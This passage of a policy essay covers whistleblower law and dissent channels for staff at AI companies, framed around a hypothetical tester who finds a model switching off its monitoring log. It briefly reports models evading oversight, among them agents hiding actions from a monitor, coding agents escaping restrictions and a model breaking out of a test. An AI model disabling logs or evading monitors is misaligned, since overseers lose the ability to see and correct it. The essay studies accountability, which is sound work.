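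If the company fires the tester, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. In the earlier example, 30 employees broke a confidentiality rule and seven of them were critics. A company that dismissed all 30 could probably meet this standard, but one that dismissed the seven critics and warned everyone else would struggle. A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

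The penalty for ignoring a framework is much weaker. Only the attorney general can seek it, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in every 18 hours or less. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to reports of violations of that Act.

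The directive also covers only reports about breaches of law, but European law prohibits more conduct. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include loss of control. The tester could argue that a company selling a model with an unreliable log has failed to do this. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true.

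She can report to an authority without telling her employer first. For these models, that is the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, but normally only after she has reported to an authority and given it three months, or sometimes six, to act. The release is nine days away, so she would need an exception, such as reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public or retaliation if she went to the authority.

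If an employer punishes an employee after she makes a report, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to prove another reason. The employer also cannot make her sign these rights away. Compensation depends on each country's law.

However, most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. A tester in San Francisco can use the Commission's tool, but she would probably struggle to get a Californian court to apply European employment law. A colleague in Dublin would have a much better chance of relying on that law. Neither SB 53 nor the directive covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law, but Britain has no AI regulator to receive such a report.

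### The securities rule and OpenAI's agreements

Rule 21F-17, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against that person, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, which the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 over its severance agreements.

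In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC has not announced any penalty against OpenAI over the complaint.

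The terms alleged in the complaint could do more harm than the non-disparagement clause that Vox exposed that May. A former employee who can't criticise the company in public may still be able to warn the government in private, but the alleged terms would have let OpenAI block those warnings too.

The securities rule helps the tester only if her concern is about investors, because a reckless release isn't a securities violation in itself. If the company has told investors that its monitoring works in every run, her four failures are evidence that it may have misled them. This route has become more important since Anthropic began selling shares to the public. Someone whose tip to the SEC succeeds can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. Federal law also gives whistleblowers who are dismissed for reporting a right to reinstatement and double back pay, but the Supreme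 Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only her boss has to rely on other laws.

### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of the gap. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

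Under this bill, the tester could argue that the chief executive had failed to respond properly to her result. She wouldn't need to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties. She would have to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove a violation, as Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. She could go to Congress, the Justice Department or her own employer, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

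According to Whistleblower Network News' *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability*, the bill would let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and then seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages in federal court. No employment contract or arbitration clause could take these rights away. Unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme, the bill offers no rewards.

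Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model could break out of its test and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The bill would make her position much stronger. They support the bill but think it leaves some pressures on AI staff unaddressed.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. On 5 November, Legal 500 still described the bill as pending. The failed attempt is weak evidence about the bill's support, because even if each of the 100 senators independently had only a 2% chance of objecting, there would be an 87% chance of at least one objection.

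Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed 50–46 in July, and debate had not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The whistleblower protections were not yet law, and if this Congress ends in January without passing them, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

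| | SB 53 | EU rules | US securities law | Federal AI bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and others | Anyone with information about a possible securities violation | Current and former employees, contractors |
| What | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the state's AI rules | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Possible securities violations | Security lapses, violations of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger |
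| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people at the company | Employer or authority, sometimes the public | SEC | Congress, Justice Department, employer |
| Main remedy | Lawsuit, early court order, legal fees | Presumption of retaliation, compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, SEC penalties | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### What critics and employers want

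Critics of the current laws mostly want them to cover more people and more kinds of danger. Restoring contractors to SB 53 would protect outsiders whom companies hire to attack their models before release. Replacing its catastrophe threshold with "substantial and specific danger" would help a tester who has a worrying result but sees no obvious way it could lead to 50 deaths. Critics also object to restrictive contracts. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, says that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reports to the government, and that 22 groups backed Grassley's bill in a letter to the Senate committee responsible for it. SB 53 already requires companies to tell staff about their rights, a provision Luskin praises in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) despite her other criticisms.

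Employers have reason to worry about trade secrets, because a warning about a model's design, such as the one The Information reported for Astra, could be very valuable to a competitor. This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a weaker one against protecting reports to an authority that keeps them confidential. California exempts employee reports from public records requests, and its attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another agency. A 2016 federal law also protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A tester who reports a danger but no violation may not be covered, so the gap in whistleblower law can also expose her to a trade secrets claim.

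Bad-faith reports are the other common concern. An employee who expects to lose his job for poor work could report an imaginary danger and then call his dismissal retaliation. SB 53 makes this easier to attempt because the company must show clearly that it would have dismissed him anyway. But a manager with a year of dated complaints about the employee's work should be able to show this, and a temporary court order doesn't stop the company from disciplining him for unrelated conduct. The EU directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information. A stricter test of belief would catch more dishonest reports, but it would also deter honest employees whose evidence is incomplete, such as a tester with four odd results.

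Industry groups' positions on SB 53 are weak evidence about these particular concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other groups wanted amendments, and Anthropic supported it. Most of the bill was about publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, so a group could have objected to those parts without objecting to the employee protections.

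### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time in December 2023. It ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones found that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised pictures from innocent prompts. When he typed only "car accident", one result showed a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car.

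He reported the problem inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, but took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to senators, and on 6 March 2024 he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone.

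Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies and appreciated their testing. Within days, CNBC found that the tool had begun blocking several of the prompts Jones had complained about. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but announced no action. Jones had published the letters and CNBC had repeated some of his tests, so publicity is more likely than the regulator to have caused the change.

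Jones had an advantage over the tester because the product was already on sale and anyone could type in the same words. He also didn't need to reveal a secret or predict a catastrophe. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so he could argue that the app's rating misled parents. But the law that created the FTC doesn't protect employees who report to it. SB 53 would hardly have helped either, even if it had existed and he had worked in California, because disturbing pictures are not a catastrophic risk and his job did not involve managing such risks.

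### How an inquiry can reveal who reported

Jones signed his letters, but many employees would rather report in secret. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline that must protect callers' identities during the initial review. Even if nobody breaks that confidence, an official who questions the company can reveal that somebody called, and managers can easily guess who if only a few people knew about the problem.

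The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an employee sees whether her boss is doing something wrong and can send an authority a report that nobody can verify. The authority then decides whether to intervene. The boss can't see the report, but he can see whether the authority intervenes, and he can threaten to punish her if it does.

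Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has reported a given release. If the authority opens inquiries only after reports, an inquiry raises that chance to 100%. The boss can then threaten to punish the tester if investigators arrive, and the tester can be certain of avoiding punishment by staying silent.

Now suppose the authority opens an inquiry after 80% of reports, and also in 20% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 lead to a report, and 80 of these lead to an inquiry. The other 900 releases lead to 180 inquiries. The chance that an inquiry followed a report is therefore

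80 ÷ (80 + 180) = 31%

A boss who punishes the tester whenever investigators arrive will now be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If three people knew about the faulty log and were equally likely to have reported it, the chance that she did is only about 10%. Carrying out the threat also hurts him more, because he will punish loyal employees and their colleagues will notice. The threat deters her less, since she could be punished even if she says nothing.

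To protect reporters in this way, the authority leaves 20 reports without an inquiry and conducts 180 inquiries that nobody asked for. If it investigated all 100 reports and kept the 180 routine inquiries, the chance that an inquiry followed a report would rise only to 36%. But the absence of an inquiry would then prove that nobody had reported, and the boss could safely reward silence. Under the 80% rule, there is a 2.7% chance that someone reported a release that drew no inquiry, so he can't be quite sure that everyone stayed silent.

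A field experiment supports the general idea. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about harassment by their supervisors. In one version, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. After correcting for the artificial complaints, the researchers found that reports of physical harassment were almost four times as common as under direct questioning, with a similar increase in reports of sexual harassment. Garment workers answering a survey are in a very different position from AI researchers writing to an attorney general, but both have the same reason to fear being identified.

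The model also shows why the number of reports can mislead. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an authority can learn more by changing how often it intervenes and observing how the number of reports responds.

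AI companies face few routine inspections by any government. The risk summaries that large developers send to California don't lead to inspections, and legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports outside reviews under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it in November to include audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

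Such audits would hide a report only if the auditors did not reveal what they already knew. An auditor who first asks about the four runs in which the model switched off its log will show the company that somebody talked. If he instead asks every developer for a random sample of logs and always interviews several testers, he can investigate her warning without revealing that he received it.

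## Procedures for settling safety disputes inside a company

A state investigation would probably take far longer than the nine days the tester has before the release. An internal procedure could be faster if it required someone senior to answer her before the release. Regulators, diplomats and space engineers have tried such procedures, and economists have asked why a firm would want employees who use them.

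### Why a chief executive might want staff who disagree

In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009), the economists Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar modelled a firm in which a decision-maker chooses between two projects and an implementer carries out his choice. Each prefers one of the projects. The decision-maker sees evidence about which project is right, while the implementer sees only which one he chose. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and the implementer works hard, which she does only if she believes in it enough.

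"Dissent" here means that the decision-maker and the person who carries out the decision prefer different options, whether or not anyone complains. If the decision-maker ignores the evidence and chooses his own favourite, an employee who dislikes that choice will put little work into it. This gives the decision-maker a reason to follow the evidence.

In a simplified example, a company can release a model now or spend another month on safeguards. The two choices are equally likely to be right, and a test identifies the right one 70% of the time. The chief executive values a successful release at 3 and a successful month of safeguards at 1. Staff value success at 1 if the company makes the choice they prefer and at 0.5 if it makes the other. The chance that they work hard is this value multiplied by the probability they give to the company's choice being right.

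Suppose the test favours safeguards.

| | Staff favour release | Staff favour safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's payoff from releasing anyway | 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.3 × 3 × 0.35 = 0.32 |
| Executive's payoff from adding safeguards | 0.7 × 1 × 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| What he does | Releases | Adds safeguards |
| Chance of success over many decisions | 25% | 37% |

The last number in each product is the chance that staff work hard. When staff share the executive's preference for releasing, he releases regardless of the test result. They learn nothing from his choice, so they give it only a 50% chance of being right. When staff favour safeguards, he follows the test, and they know that even a release they dislike has a 70% chance of being right.

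Disagreement reduces motivation. If the test were right only 55% of the time, the executive would ignore it in both cases. Staff who favour safeguards would then work hard on only a quarter of his releases instead of half, and the chance of success would be 12.5% instead of 25%. In the model, dissent raises the chance of success when the evidence is good enough to be worth following.

The result also depends on the executive needing these particular people. If contractors or AI agents would work equally hard on either choice, he would compare 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and release the model despite the test result. Launching a finished model may also require little effort from the tester. The argument is stronger for a long research project that only a few experts can carry out. The argument also covers only what the two people in the firm care about, so harm to outsiders matters only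 if one of them cares about it.

Some evidence comes from ordinary companies. In a 2013 paper with Julien Sauvagnat, the same economists found that firms were more profitable, and did better after large acquisitions, when more of their top executives had joined before the current chief executive took over. These executives may be more willing to challenge their boss. But a new chief executive at a struggling firm may replace more of the old team, which would produce some of the same pattern.

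### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who thinks the agency has taken an unsafe position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. She first tries to settle the matter with her supervisor, then submits a written statement. If the agency accepts the case, a senior manager appoints a three-person panel, and she can propose candidates for one of the seats. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the members should ideally have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can represent the employee if she wants to stay anonymous.

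The panel and the employee who objected agree on what the dispute is about. The panel then investigates and writes a report, and the senior manager must decide. The goal is to finish the whole process in about 120 days. The employee can appeal the decision, usually to the agency's top staff official. Staff who object to a document that managers haven't yet signed can use a separate non-concurrence process, which requires the manager to address the objection before signing.

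Employees file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. One came from Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In July 2013 he argued that a recently discovered fault could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner proved the equipment would survive. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a detailed answer, but it took 14 months, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

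In 2016, seven engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who were worried about an electrical flaw at nearly every American nuclear plant petitioned the agency as private citizens. They evidently didn't think the internal route was enough. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using government dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally occurred even at agencies that forbid it.

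### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could challenge foreign policy without going through their bosses. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state, and the office passes them to the department's leaders. Under the department's long-standing rules, the office must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally reply in substance within 30 to 60. The writer has no right of appeal.

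Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report disagreements from those that try to resolve them. The Dissent Channel mainly reports them. In recent decades diplomats have usually sent a few messages a year, and the best-known ones had little visible effect. In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a memo calling for military strikes against the Syrian government. Someone leaked it to The New York Times, but the policy stayed the same. About 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in January 2017. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that they should "get with the program or they can go", which probably discouraged later dissent.

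On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the city could fall soon after US troops left and urging a faster evacuation. The State Department said that Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the cable and that the staff got a reply. On 14 July, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, so officials had almost certainly planned the flights before the cable arrived. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the end of the normal reply period.

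### Technical authority at NASA

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of foam had hit its wing during the launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't obtain them. The accident board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements along with its schedule and budget. It recommended giving the power to waive those requirements to an independent authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

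NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in July 2005. A year later it moved much of the work to engineers at its field centres, who still had a reporting line separate from the programme's. An engineer who disagrees with a decision now works with the other side to write down the facts, the competing positions and the recommendations, and they present the dispute jointly to the next level of management. If she still disagrees, she can appeal level by level to NASA's administrator. The process has no general deadline, but leaders hear serious unresolved disagreements at a review before each flight.

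At one of these reviews in June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam could come off its tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July.

Griffin knew who objected and why before he decided, unlike the NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch. But the procedure left the final choice to the person responsible for the flight schedule. An independent authority does not guarantee good engineering either. On the first flight after Columbia, a large piece of foam came off the tank despite two years of work to prevent it, and the flight avoided another disaster only because the foam missed the shuttle.

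### Reporting channels at AI companies

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors in March 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic's October 2024 safety framework let staff report possible violations anonymously to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive could go to the board. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that, of the seven companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

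California's SB 53 requires large developers to let staff whose work covers critical safety risks report concerns anonymously through an internal channel. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update. At least every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. The law doesn't require the company to postpone anything in response to a report.

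| | Who must answer | By when | Appeal | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC opinion | Senior manager, after a panel's report | Goal of about 120 days | Usually the top staff official | No |
| Dissent Channel | Policy Planning Staff | Normally 30–60 working days | None | No |
| NASA dissent | Next level of management | No general deadline | Up to the administrator | Leaders hear serious disputes before a flight |
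| SB 53 internal channel | The company | Monthly updates | None in the law | No |

Only NASA's procedure is designed around a launch date. If the tester used her company's channel nine days before the release, the first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the release.

The companies' own frameworks offer little more. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve and found a median score of 20% for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 75%, so better rules are possible. These scores measure written commitments, not how companies handle objections in practice.

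OpenAI could truthfully say it had internal channels for raising concerns even after its executives had put the schedule ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring. A board can intervene, but only if it hears about the dispute in time and wants to act. No public account shows OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reversing a release decision after a complaint from staff.

### Access for outside evaluators

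An evaluator working inside the company could give the tester someone to talk to whose promotion doesn't depend on her managers. The evaluator could also check her result and publish its findings.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

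Excluding architectures leaves out the kind of information at the centre of the dispute over hidden reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. METR could still measure how well monitors catch a model misbehaving, but it would have to judge a new design without seeing its architecture. A tester who objected to the design itself might not be allowed to explain why.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which Reuters notes raises concerns about their independence.

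OpenAI first tried a smaller arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

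OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times. Under the agreement, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redacted findings, though they expected more openness in future.

Such terms can greatly affect how much a reader learns. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its August report on the Hugging Face attack, stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. That let readers treat the report as nearly complete. The terms had been quite different in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

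In November, OpenAI began a wider programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluator can take a disagreement about access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI staff use, but the committee will receive the full findings. This gives the directors information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023.

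The programme offers less to an ordinary employee who wants to raise a warning. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That makes the programme much less useful to a tester who fears retaliation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can reveal that OpenAI refused, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz.

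Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz makes the more basic criticism that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore evaluate a model very well without ever looking at how managers handled the tester's objection.

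### Whether a channel only absorbs complaints

The historian Hannah Gurman argued in 2011 that the State Department designed its Dissent Channel largely to contain dissent. Officials worried about leaks and public protest, and the channel gave unhappy diplomats a private place to object. An AI company could use a hotline in the same way. A manager who is tired of arguing with a tester about the log can tell her to file a report, and the company can tell the press that it takes every report seriously. The tester may then spend weeks waiting for an answer instead of pressing her case.

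The Dissent Channel's record partly supports this. Its messages rarely seem to change policy, and the rules allow replies long after a decision has taken effect. But the Syria memo leaked and the travel ban message became public almost immediately, so the channel is also poor at keeping dissent private.

A low success rate alone doesn't prove that a channel is a sham. Peck's panel may have been right about Diablo Canyon, and a company that accepted every objection would give every employee a veto. Suppose staff file 40 objections in a year and the company changes two decisions. An outside reviewer could examine ten of the 38 rejected objections, chosen at random. The channel probably works if she thinks the company was wrong about one of them, but if she thinks it was wrong about six, the channel mostly collects complaints without correcting mistakes. No AI company is known to have published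 figures like these, or to have said how many objectors still worked there a year later.

An objection that fails still leaves a dated record that directors, a court or an investigator can use later, and executives can't claim they didn't know. Although this helps after an accident, the tester who objected wanted to prevent one.

The best remedy is probably to delay a disputed decision until the safety concern has been answered. In a plan for a hypothetical government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any technical employee halt a training run immediately. The employee would have to justify the halt in writing, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board having the final say. She acknowledges that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, which is one reason the pause would lapse without senior approval.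 Toyota has a similar rule on its production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault.

A company could apply a milder version to releases. In the earlier example of lost warnings, twelve releases a year produced about two warnings, half of them correct. If each warning paused a release for three days while people outside the tester's chain of command reviewed it, the company would lose about six days a year. It would lose more if employees objected more often once objections had an effect, and even a three-day delay might be hard to accept when a rival was launching. But the tester raised her warning nine days before the release, so she would have an answer six days before it.
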